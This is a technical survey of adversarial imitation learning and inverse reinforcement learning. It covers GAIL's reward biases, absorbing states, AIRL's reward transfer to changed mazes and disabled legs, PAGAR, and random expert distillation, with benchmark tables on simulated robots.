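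They tested the idea on a simulated humanoid that learned each skill from one motion-capture clip of a human actor. The table gives the average joint-angle error in radians; lower is better.

| Skill | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | GAIL with noisy inputs | GAIL with bottleneck | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 3.01 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 2.88 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
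| Dance | 2.93 | 1.31 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Running | 2.63 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 2.88 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck cut GAIL's error by more than half on every skill except running, where the error was already small. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the inputs helped on three skills and hurt on two. Cloning failed completely, even though it had 10,000 samples from policies trained on the hand-written reward and the adversarial methods had the equivalent of about 100 samples from the clip. When the demonstration was a video instead of motion-capture data, only the version with the bottleneck learned to run.

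Changes other than the bottleneck also reduced errors. An earlier adversarial design, which Peng and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, had an error of 1.33 on the backflip. Their own network design without the bottleneck reduced this to 0.74, a larger improvement than adding the bottleneck then produced. They also tried a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator from changing its output sharply between similar inputs. Together with the bottleneck, it reduced the errors on dance and running to 0.15 and 0.10, below those of the hand-written reward. The hand-written reward remained the best option on the other three skills, provided someone could write one.

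### Some rewards pay for long episodes and others for short ones

Kostrikov and colleagues found another problem in the formula that turns D into a reward. GAIL's −ln(1 − D) is always positive, while another common choice, ln D, is always negative. Both increase with D, so at any single step both give the more expert-like action a higher reward. But an episode may end early, because the robot has fallen or has finished its task. The learner then receives zero reward for the remaining steps, which is less than it would get by continuing under GAIL's formula and more than it would get under ln D.

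Suppose an expert finishes a task in 50 steps. A policy that does the same, with D at 0.5 throughout, earns 50 × 0.69, or about 35. A policy that idles for 1,000 steps with D at 0.1 earns 1,000 × 0.105, or about 105. Idling earns three times as much even though the discriminator correctly scores it as unlike the expert.

With ln D as the reward, the policy may learn to end the episode early. Suppose the expert walks for the full 1,000 steps. A policy that walks the same way at D = 0.5 gets a total reward of 1,000 × ln 0.5, or about −693. A policy that falls over after 10 steps at D = 0.01 imitates the expert much less well but gets a much higher total of 10 × ln 0.01, or about −46.

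These totals leave out discounting. With γ = 0.99, quitting still brings a smaller penalty than walking, but finishing the 50-step task now earns 27 and idling only 11. However, an idler can earn more by staying close to what the expert does. In a small example from Kostrikov and colleagues, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, then to 2 again and on to the goal. The best discriminator between the two gives a D of ½ to the step from 1 to 2, ⅔ to the step to the goal, and 0 to the step back. In natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the policy collect the reward for the first step twice. The direct route would earn more only if γ were below about 0.73.

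Kostrikov and colleagues also trained a Hopper policy without demonstrations. They froze an untrained discriminator so that it returned 0.5 for every pair, which gave Hopper the same positive reward at every step until it fell. The resulting policy scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Some of the apparent success of imitation on Hopper may therefore have come from a reward for staying upright.

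This casts some doubt on the original GAIL results. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) points out that episodes of Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid end when the robot falls, and that longer episodes go with better behaviour. GAIL's formula happens to suit all four. HalfCheetah is a cleaner test because its episodes never end early, as noted in *imitation* (2022), a paper about a software library of imitation algorithms. GAIL scored 4,516 on HalfCheetah with four demonstrations, against −494 for cloning. Even on Hopper, the constant reward reached only a third of the expert's score, while GAIL matched the expert. The bias probably raised GAIL's scores on several tasks, but the discriminator clearly contributed too.

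A reward formula that can take either sign, such as the ln D − ln(1 − D) that Fu and colleagues use, can still encourage the wrong behaviour. Early in training, the discriminator correctly classifies nearly everything the policy does, so D is below ½ and the reward is negative at nearly every step. The policy may then learn to end the episode before it learns to imitate the expert.

The bias can differ between implementations of the same algorithm. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small tests in which the agent can either end an episode early or keep it going. Every step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when longer episodes earned more reward and did worse than random when they earned less. A third did the reverse. A researcher comparing GAIL with a new method on Hopper could therefore get quite different results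 depending on which implementation they used.

### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy builds on the standard convention that when an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state and stays there forever. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives this state a reward of zero, which is harmless when a programmer has chosen all the other rewards with that in mind but causes trouble when a discriminator produces them.

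The remedy is to let the discriminator judge the absorbing state too. The learner adds the state to the end of every completed episode, the expert's as well as its own, and marks it with an extra coordinate that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The total reward from the last real step onwards becomes

r(last state, last action) + γ r(absorbing state) / (1 − γ).

In the 50-step task with γ = 0.99, the expert's demonstrations now contain the absorbing state. A policy that finishes as the expert does visits this state equally often, so D is ½ there and the policy receives a reward of 0.69 at every later step. Finishing now gives a return of 69 instead of 27, while idling still gives 11. In the walking task with ln D, the absorbing state appears only in the records of policies that fall. If D is 0.01 there, falling after 10 steps gives a return of −461 instead of −44, compared with −69 for walking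 on. The same correction raises the return for finishing and lowers it for falling because it uses evidence about how the expert's episodes ended.

In practice, adding the infinite sum of later rewards to the last reward made training much less stable. Kostrikov and colleagues instead let the reinforcement learning algorithm estimate the value of the absorbing state the same way it does for every other state.

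They tested this on a simulated Kuka robot arm, which had to reach for one of three blocks or push one block next to another. People had demonstrated both tasks in virtual reality. With GAIL's usual reward and no treatment of absorbing states, the arm failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. With the full Discriminator-Actor-Critic algorithm, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. In a much larger comparison of reward formulas, Orsini and colleagues later found that −ln(1 − D) performed far better than the others on tasks with variable episode lengths, but that this advantage disappeared once they added absorbing states.

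Discriminator-Actor-Critic also reuses stored experience, which cut the amount of simulated practice by a factor of 10 on average. This change is unrelated to the bias, but it partly fixed GAIL's need for so much practice.

Absorbing states help less when an episode can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) uses a small grid world with four coloured doors. Opening any door ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. The paper's version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic opened the red door 26% of the time, about as often as a policy that picks doors at random. All four doors lead to the same absorbing state and earn the same large reward from it, so only the last few steps can separate success from failure.

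The formula ln D − ln(1 − D), without absorbing states, succeeded 97% of the time on this task and at least 91% of the time on the four others that Jena and colleagues tried. They argue that it removes both biases, because a detour now earns a negative reward that cancels its gain. But their proof assumes a discriminator that already recognises every expert action, while Kostrikov and colleagues' objection concerns early training, when the discriminator rejects nearly everything. The experiments were also small, with three training runs per method, and they used a version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic that Jena and colleagues had rewritten without the reuse of old experience. Still, the experiments show that absorbing states are not a complete fix.

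### Making every episode the same length

A simpler way to remove the bias, at least in a simulator, is to never end an episode early. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, adding a constant to the reward adds the same total to every policy, so it no longer matters whether the rewards are positive or negative. The *imitation* library's versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker continue the episode after a fall, and the robot has to get up or spend the remaining steps on the ground.

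Fixed-length episodes also remove a source of information that absorbing states leave in place. If an episode ends when the robot falls, the learner can pick up that falling matters without learning it from the expert. The documentation for the imitation library calls this an information leak. It says that absorbing states only let every algorithm exploit the leak equally, and it strongly recommends testing imitation methods only on fixed-length episodes.

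Researchers have only partly followed this advice. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used fixed episodes of 1,000 steps for Hopper and the other simulated bodies. They kept variable lengths for MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, because fixed lengths made performance significantly worse.

They focused on the reward formula, which they considered a neglected cause of unstable training. They had a language model combine and modify existing formulas, written as short programs. For each candidate, they trained a policy on a miniature Space Invaders game and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's. The best formula beat the human-designed ones, including GAIL's, in overall performance on the remaining games and the simulated bodies. The search did not require formulas to be derived from a distance between occupancy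 measures, so the new reward has no counterpart to Ho and Ermon's proof that the best policy matches the expert.

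## Changed mazes and disabled legs: testing whether a learned reward transfers

GAIL produces a policy but no usable reward. If someone moves a wall in the maze or disables one of the agent's legs, the policy may be useless, and there is no reward for training a new one. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), Fu and colleagues redesigned the discriminator so that training would also produce a usable reward, and they tested that reward under both kinds of change.

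### A discriminator with a score inside it

AIRL's discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The learner already knows this probability, so it trains only the score f. When the policy matches the expert, D is ½ everywhere, just as in GAIL. But D can equal ½ only if exp(f) = π(a|s), so f ends up as the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. If the expert turns left 90% of the time and right 10%, f is −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right.

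During training, the policy receives the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π(a|s). The second term averages to the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises f plus a bonus for randomness, as in maximum entropy IRL. The training loop otherwise resembles GAIL's. An earlier proposal applied the same formula to whole trajectories, but Fu and colleagues found that this version learned very poorly because its estimates were too noisy.

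The score f is not yet an objective. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that f contains only the expert's action probabilities, which a good behavioural clone also estimates. An agent trained on f in a changed maze would be rewarded for repeating the expert's moves from the old maze.

### Shaping is harmless until the environment changes

Reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Over a long run, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except −Φ(starting state). This changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

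Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, S, A and B. In S, button a leads to A and button b leads to B, and the agent returns to S from either one. The reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so the best plan is to keep pressing a. A shaped version of this reward instead gives +1 for pressing a, −1 for pressing b and nothing for returning, which leaves the best plan unchanged.

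Suppose the wires are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. Under the true reward, the agent should switch to b. Under the shaped reward, it keeps pressing a and loses 1 on every round trip. The shaped reward fails because it is tied to a button instead of to the place where the button used to lead.

### Behaviour fixes the reward only up to shaping

Kang explains that a learner can identify the reward of a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 only up to shaping, even if it knows the transitions, the discount factor and the expert's exact action probabilities. In this setting, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who stated it for this kind of IRL in 2021.

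The reason takes only a few lines. Write V(s) for the soft value of a state, ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summed over the actions. The Boltzmann formula then says that ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Since Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state,

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V(s′)).

The demonstrations supply ln π but not V. For any choice of V, the formula returns a reward under which the expert would behave exactly as observed. The rewards from two choices, V₁ and V₂, differ by U(s) − γ × (average of U(s′)), where U = V₁ − V₂. This difference is a shaping term with potential −U.

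Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward function has 100 numbers. The five action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the expert's behaviour provides only four free numbers per state, or 80 in all. The remaining 20 are the potentials, one for each state, and more data from the same environment can't determine them.

Economists usually deal with this by fixing the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine. If the anchor's reward is set to zero, the formula above becomes an equation for V with exactly one solution, which determines every other reward. For the original environment, Kang is right to call the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because some reward of this form can explain any behaviour the model allows. But if the anchor's true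 reward varies by state, setting it to zero produces a shaped reward, with the same risks as in the swapped-wires example. The anchor's assumed reward therefore has to be correct if the learned reward will be used in another environment.

### How AIRL tries to remove the shaping

AIRL takes a different approach and restricts what the reward can depend on. Fu and colleagues split the score into two learned functions:

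f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward to keep, and h is a potential that is meant to absorb the shaping and be discarded after training. Because g depends only on the current state, it cannot reward one action more than another in the same state.

They proved that this works under four assumptions:

1. The true reward depends only on the state.
2. Each action has only one possible result in each state.
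3. The states are all linked. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.
4. Training reaches the exact optimum, where f equals the expert's log-probabilities.

Then g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the expert's soft value V plus a constant.

At the optimum,

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

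If state s can lead to both x and y, this equation holds with either of them as s′. Only the terms in h(s′) and V(s′) change, so h − V must be the same at x and y. Chains of such pairs connect all the states, so h − V equals a constant c everywhere. Substituting this into the equation gives g = r + (1 − γ)c.

As with GAIL's always-positive reward, the constant matters only if the agent can end an episode early.

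The third assumption is easy to violate. Suppose a piece on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. It therefore alternates between black and white squares, so adding 1 to the reward of every black square gives all policies the same bonus. If a learned reward included this bonus by mistake, no demonstration would reveal it. But if a new rule lets the piece stand still, an agent trained on this reward may stay on a black square just to collect the bonus. Letting the piece stand still in the original environment would have fixed the problem.

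The second assumption is also necessary. Fu and colleagues state a companion theorem without it, but a small example contradicts that theorem. The example has two rooms and two buttons that do nothing, and a coin flip decides which room comes next. The rooms are linked, but a Boltzmann-rational expert presses both buttons equally often whichever room it prefers. Every state-only reward fits this behaviour, and most of them will be wrong once the buttons affect which room comes next. Kang gives the stronger condition that random environments require, which is that the actions must change the odds of the next state in enough different ways that only a constant potential has the same average after every action.

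Restricting the reward to states also limits which preferences it can express. Fu and colleagues proved that a reward that works under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state, but many real preferences are about actions, such as a dislike of sharp braking. The button reward in the earlier corridor example also depends on the action, so AIRL's state-only version could not represent it.

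### The moved wall and the missing legs

Fu and colleagues began with small random environments of 16 states and 4 actions, where they could compare the learned reward directly with the true one. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward, while the version that also let g depend on the action learned a shaped reward.

The two larger tests used simulated bodies. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. In the demonstrations, the point went left around a wall, but in the test maze the only way through was on the right. In the second, a four-legged robot called the Ant learned to run forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a new gait.

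Each reward was learned in the original environment, frozen, and then used to train a new policy in the changed one. For GAIL, the policy itself was carried over. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| What the agent had in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
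| Whole-trajectory method, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the Ant, it was the only learned reward that got the robot moving forwards. The robot turned to face the way it was going and crawled on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% of what the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward.

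GAIL's failure is expected, since a policy for four working legs has little chance with two. Comparing the two versions of AIRL is more informative, because both retrained in the changed environment. Removing the action from g turned failure into success on both tasks. The whole-trajectory method also used a state-only reward and failed, but it had trouble even with the original tasks, so its failure is weak evidence about transfer.

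Some of the success may be due to choices outside the theory. For these tasks, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a neural network for h, which limited how complicated g could be. Because an adversarial reward tends to suit only the latest policy, they also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

Restricting the reward to states sometimes lowered scores when transfer was not the aim. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one.

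### Later attempts to repeat the result

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite three papers from 2020 to 2022 that reported poor transfer with AIRL, even when the policy was trained with a more efficient algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC reuses stored experience and adds an entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues argue that SAC caused the poor transfer.

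They compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience. They tried each algorithm both for learning the reward in the original environment and for training a new policy in the changed one. The five tests were three pairs of mazes, the Ant with disabled legs and an Ant with legs twice as long. In all five, learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC came close to the results of training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

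This is useful practical evidence that transfer can depend on a part of the method that AIRL's theory doesn't specify. The reason is less clear. The 2024 paper attributes the effect to SAC's entropy bonus, but its proof assumes that only the learner receives this bonus, whereas in Fu and colleagues' theory the expert does too. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, instead attributes the effect to the extra variance from learning on stored data.

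Both papers also replace Fu and colleagues' linking assumption with a condition on the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. Subtracting the identity matrix must leave a matrix whose rank is one less than the number of states. The follow-up shows that large random matrices almost always satisfy this condition, and concludes that AIRL is not the cause of poor transfer. But the two rooms with broken buttons also satisfy it, because every entry of their transition matrix is ½ and the subtraction leaves a matrix of rank 1. Nobody could recover the expert's reward in those rooms. The condition therefore does not guarantee that the reward can be recovered, and the papers' theory supports AIRL less well than their experiments do.

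### Watching the expert in several environments

A learner can also reduce the ambiguity by watching the expert in a different environment. In the three-state example, a single demonstration after the wires have been swapped is very informative, because the expert switches to button b, which the shaped reward cannot explain. Counting suggests that this works more generally. With 20 states and 5 actions, one environment provides 80 of the 100 numbers and a second provides another 80, so two can be enough to determine everything except an overall constant. They are not enough if the second environment mostly repeats the first.

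In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates the task. In each round, the learner picks an environment from a fixed list. The environments share the expert's reward but differ in their dynamics. This suits cases such as a driving simulator, where road conditions are easy to change but a skilled driver's time is expensive.

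The reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, the algorithm calculates how much the best policy would change if the weights changed slightly in each direction. If a change in the weights would not affect the policy, demonstrations in that environment provide no information about it. Shaping is the main example, and rewards in unreachable states are another. After a warm-up that cycles through all the environments, the algorithm repeatedly chooses the one where the policy is most sensitive to changes in the directions in which the weights are still uncertain after earlier demonstrations.

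Villin and colleagues proved that, after the warm-up, the largest shortfall in any listed environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on the number of listed environments. An environment outside the list may have a second error, caused by parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and further demonstrations cannot remove it.

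Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, and those that could use several environments drew on a list of ten. The researchers measured the largest shortfall across 1,000 new environments. In an "even" list, all the environments differ from each other to a similar degree, while an "uneven" list mixes near-duplicates with outliers. The table shows shortfalls multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

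| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL's reward from one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With the even list, nearly all of the improvement came from using several environments rather than from actively choosing them. With the uneven list, active choice reduced the shortfall by about a third compared with using the environments in turn.

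The lower half of the table is evidence against the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. A reward learned in one environment did worse in new ones than copying the expert's actions. One plausible reason is that an agent trained on a wrong reward learns to exploit its errors, while a clone only repeats behaviour that suited the original environment. GAIL's reward did worst, as its flat discriminator would suggest.

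Villin and colleagues also used a set of 100 random mazes with 49 cells and up to three reachable goals. Without a warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered evenly around these, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary cells. A person in a sealed maze would probably do something else, such as test the walls or give up, and the learner would then draw the wrong conclusion.

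The proof covers the method with the warm-up, but the version without it performed better in both experiments. Villin and colleagues suspect the warm-up is too cautious. They assume the level of randomness in the expert's choices is known, and their environments are small enough to solve exactly. No one has yet shown the same gains in an environment like the Ant.

### Rewards that fit the data but not the task

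These methods are all designed to narrow the candidate rewards to one. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong goal when demonstrations are few or come from a different environment. The reward that fits the data best may still misrepresent the task, and an agent that maximises it may fail.

They define a task by the set of policies that count as acceptable. A reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. Fitting the data is a weaker requirement. For example, a reward for staying close to the demonstrated path gives the expert a top score, but it may also rank a robot that stops just short of the target above one that reaches it by a detour.

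Their remedy, called PAGAR, keeps every reward under which the expert does nearly as well as the best possible policy. It then looks for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them, as measured by regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score under the same reward. Suppose two rewards fit the demonstrations, and each has a best possible score of 10. Policy A scores 10 under the first and 2 under the second, while policy B scores 8 and 7. A's largest regret is 8 and B's is 3, so PAGAR selects B, whereas an IRL algorithm that had learned only the first reward would have selected A.

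In practice, PAGAR trains two policies and a reward network together. One policy, the antagonist, learns to maximise the current reward, so its score estimates the best possible one. The reward network is trained to find a reward that fits the demonstrations and widens the gap between the antagonist's score and that of the other policy, the protagonist. The protagonist learns to close that gap and is the policy to use after training.

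Zhou and Li tested this in small grid worlds where the agent sees only the area in front of it and succeeds by reaching a target. They collected ten demonstrations on one type of map, then had each method practise on harder maps without any new demonstrations. PAGAR learned better policies on the harder maps than GAIL, GAIL with the information bottleneck, and IQ-Learn, a newer method. It also needed less practice than GAIL with the bottleneck when both had a single demonstration from the map they were training on.

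PAGAR's advantage was smaller on simulated robots. Zhou and Li added it to RECOIL, a method that learns only from stored data. Average scores rose from 107 to 111 on Hopper, from 81 to 93 on HalfCheetah and from 113 to 121 on Ant, and stayed at 108 on Walker. The HalfCheetah gain is hard to interpret because RECOIL's scores without PAGAR varied widely across only four runs.

Zhou and Li prove that the protagonist will be acceptable if the set of candidate rewards includes aligned ones and some policy has low regret under every reward in the set. Nobody can check the first condition without knowing the task. A threshold determines the size of the set, and they suggest adjusting it according to how well the learned policy performs, which requires someone who can recognise success. The expert's own policy should meet the second condition in the original environment, but after the map changes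 there may be no policy that does.

PAGAR also doesn't try to recover the expert's reward. It trains a policy for one environment to be safe under several interpretations of the demonstrations. If the environment changes again, the learner has to repeat the training in the new one.

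## Driving from one demonstration: rewards distilled from expert data

In adversarial imitation, the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) proposed computing the reward once, from the demonstrations alone, and then keeping it fixed. This turns imitation into a single ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The method, RED, rewards the policy for staying among states and actions that are familiar from the expert's data. It measures familiarity with a technique that other researchers had invented to reward agents for reaching unfamiliar states.

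### Copying a random network

That technique is random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* to make game-playing agents seek out new things. It uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it turns every input into a fixed but meaningless list of numbers. The predictor network learns to output the same numbers. It becomes good at this for inputs that resemble its training data and stays bad at it elsewhere. Its squared error,

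L(s,a) = ‖predictor(s,a) − target(s,a)‖²,

therefore indicates how unfamiliar an input is. Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on whatever the agent had seen and rewarded the agent for finding high errors. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are hundreds of steps apart, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. RED instead trains the predictor only on the expert's state-action pairs, then rewards the policy for keeping the error low.

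This would fail if the predictor learned to copy the target on every input, since nothing would then look unfamiliar. A perfect copy is possible because the two networks can have the same design. Burda and colleagues checked for this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The fewer examples of the other digit it had seen, the larger its error on new ones, so it had not learned to copy the target on every input. Wang and colleagues found the same with expert demonstrations.

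Even familiar inputs can produce a high error if the right answer is partly random or too complicated for the predictor, and more data won't fix this. Using a fixed target network with the same design as the predictor rules out both causes. Training can still stop short of the best fit, which in RED would make some of the expert's own actions look unfamiliar. The inputs also need rescaling to a standard range, because a random network can't adjust to data that is too large or too small.

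### Why a low error should indicate the expert's behaviour

Wang and colleagues justify RED as a way of estimating the expert's support, which is roughly the set of state-action pairs that the expert might produce. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and has only a few actions to choose from, a reward of 1 on the support and 0 elsewhere is enough, because a learner that tries every action will find the expert's. With a continuous action such as a steering angle, the learner would almost never hit the right value by chance, so the reward has to fall off gradually, giving some reward to actions close to the expert's.

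A small linear example shows how the prediction error can provide this. Describe each state-action pair by two numbers, x and y, and suppose the expert's pairs all have y = 0. The target computes 2x + 3y. A linear predictor that starts with both weights at zero learns the weight of 2 on x but never changes its weight on y, because y is always zero in its training data. It therefore computes 2x, and its squared error is (3y)², which is zero for the expert's pairs, 0.09 at y = 0.1 and 9 at y = 1.

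The example also shows two ways to fail. First, if the target has zero weight on y, the error is zero everywhere, though averaging over many random targets makes this very unlikely. Second, a pair with x = 100 and y = 0 gets zero error even if the expert never went near it, because a linear model cannot distinguish the part of the line the expert used from the rest. Wang and colleagues draw on earlier mathematical work showing that richer features, such as those behind the Gaussian kernel (a standard measure of similarity between points), can separate any closed set from its surroundings. With those features, enough data, and random targets that cover all directions evenly, the average error is zero on the support and positive everywhere else.

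The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because nobody knows how to sample a network's weights so that the resulting functions cover all directions evenly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their practical method lacks the kernel version's theoretical backing. RED also uses one target network with many outputs instead of many separate targets.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains more precisely what the error measures. If many networks of the same design start from different random weights and train on the same inputs, their predictions agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere. Researchers commonly use the variance of these predictions to measure uncertainty. The paper proves that, for infinitely wide networks, half the average distillation error equals this variance.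 The linear example shows where the half comes from. The target's weight on y and the predictor's starting weight are independent random numbers, so the variance of their difference is twice that of either one. The outputs of a single infinitely wide network also behave like independent networks, which supports RED's shortcut. In experiments with ten training points, the match improved as the networks got wider, but it is still unclear how well it holds for networks of ordinary width.

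### Turning the error into a reward

RED's reward is

r(s,a) = exp(−σL(s,a)),

which is 1 when the error is zero and approaches 0 as the error grows. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. With σ = 10, an error of 0.01 earns 0.90, while errors of 1 and 1.5 earn 0.00005 and 0.0000003. A policy that improves from 1.5 to 1 sees almost no change in its reward, so a policy that starts far from the expert gets no guidance. With σ = 1, those two errors earn 0.37 and 0.22, which is a useful difference. But an error of 0.05 then earns 0.95, where σ = 10 would give 0.61, so the reward is less sensitive to small departures from the expert. One value of σ has to serve both ends of training.

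Wang and colleagues chose σ so that most of the expert's own pairs scored close to 1. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) point out in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* that this rule doesn't determine σ. Taken literally, the rule is best satisfied by σ = 0, which gives every action a reward of 1. They instead set σ from the typical distances within the expert data.

With a reasonable σ, the reward can fall off smoothly near the expert. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) reports that for two simulated bodies, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the reward was close to 1 for the expert's transitions and fell gradually as the added noise increased.

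### A toy task and five simulated bodies

Wang and colleagues first compared RED with GAIL and two other methods on a task with a single decision. The state is a random number between −1 and 1, the action is −1 or 1, and the reward is their product, so the expert picks the action with the same sign as the state. The methods learned from between 5 and 100 expert decisions. One of the two other methods, generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), rewards an action for being more similar to the expert's data than to the learner's. The other replaces RED's random target with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and does so badly when the input is unfamiliar.

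RED and the autoencoder learned the expert's policy fastest. GAIL also learned it, but with a large discriminator its reward gradually became arbitrary in parts of the state space. GMMIL sometimes produced a wrong reward, and its policy kept oscillating. Wang and colleagues say that RED recovered the correct reward almost perfectly. RED's reward presumably does rank the actions correctly, but an ideal support-based reward cannot show how much a decision matters. It gives 1 for the right action in every state, while the true reward for that action is 0.9 in state 0.9 and 0.01 in state 0.01.

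The next test used five of the simulated bodies from the GAIL experiments, with four demonstrations each. Scores are averages over 50 episodes, followed by the standard deviation.

| Task | GAIL | GMMIL | Autoencoder | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 7 | 3,309 ± 26 | 3,478 ± 3 | 3,626 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,516 ± 550 | 3,464 ± 477 | 3,381 ± 102 | 3,072 ± 85 |
| Reacher | −32 ± 40 | −12 ± 5 | −11 ± 6 | −10 ± 5 |
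| Walker2d | 4,878 ± 2,848 | 2,967 ± 702 | 4,098 ± 118 | 4,481 ± 21 |
| Ant | 3,187 ± 904 | failed | 3,779 ± 423 | 3,553 ± 349 |

RED was clearly worse than GAIL only on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, GAIL had the higher average but varied widely between episodes, and RED's standard deviation was less than a hundredth of GAIL's. A robot that walks fairly well every time may be more useful than one that sometimes walks very well and sometimes falls over. Wang and colleagues attribute RED's consistency to its fixed reward.

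On HalfCheetah and Ant, RED and the autoencoder did well only when the policy started as a behavioural clone of the expert, while GAIL could start from a random policy. This is consistent with the reward formula. A random policy on a four-legged robot behaves nothing like the expert, so all its attempts earn about the same reward. GAIL has a similar problem when its discriminator becomes too accurate, but the discriminator keeps adjusting to the current policy, while RED's reward stays fixed.

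The comparison with GAIL is also less direct than it appears in the table. GAIL's scores on four of the tasks are identical to those Ho and Ermon published three years earlier, so Wang and colleagues apparently reused them. Those scores came from thinned demonstrations, whereas the RED experiments used full trajectories, according to the RED team's follow-up paper, *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020). RED therefore had about twenty times as much expert data as GAIL, although it trained for far fewer simulated steps, at most 5 million.

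When the team repeated the test with thinned demonstrations, RED did far worse. It scored 1,056 on Hopper, 1,005 on Ant and −0.2 on HalfCheetah, while GAIL scored 3,826, 1,013 and 4,605. The Hopper score is close to the roughly 1,000 that Kostrikov and colleagues obtained with a constant reward, so the robot may have learned little more than to stay upright. If the team also left out the cloned starting policies, that could explain some of the failure on HalfCheetah and Ant, but not on Hopper. RED appears to need dense coverage of the expert's path, which is plausible because it gives low reward to behavior unlike the demonstrations.

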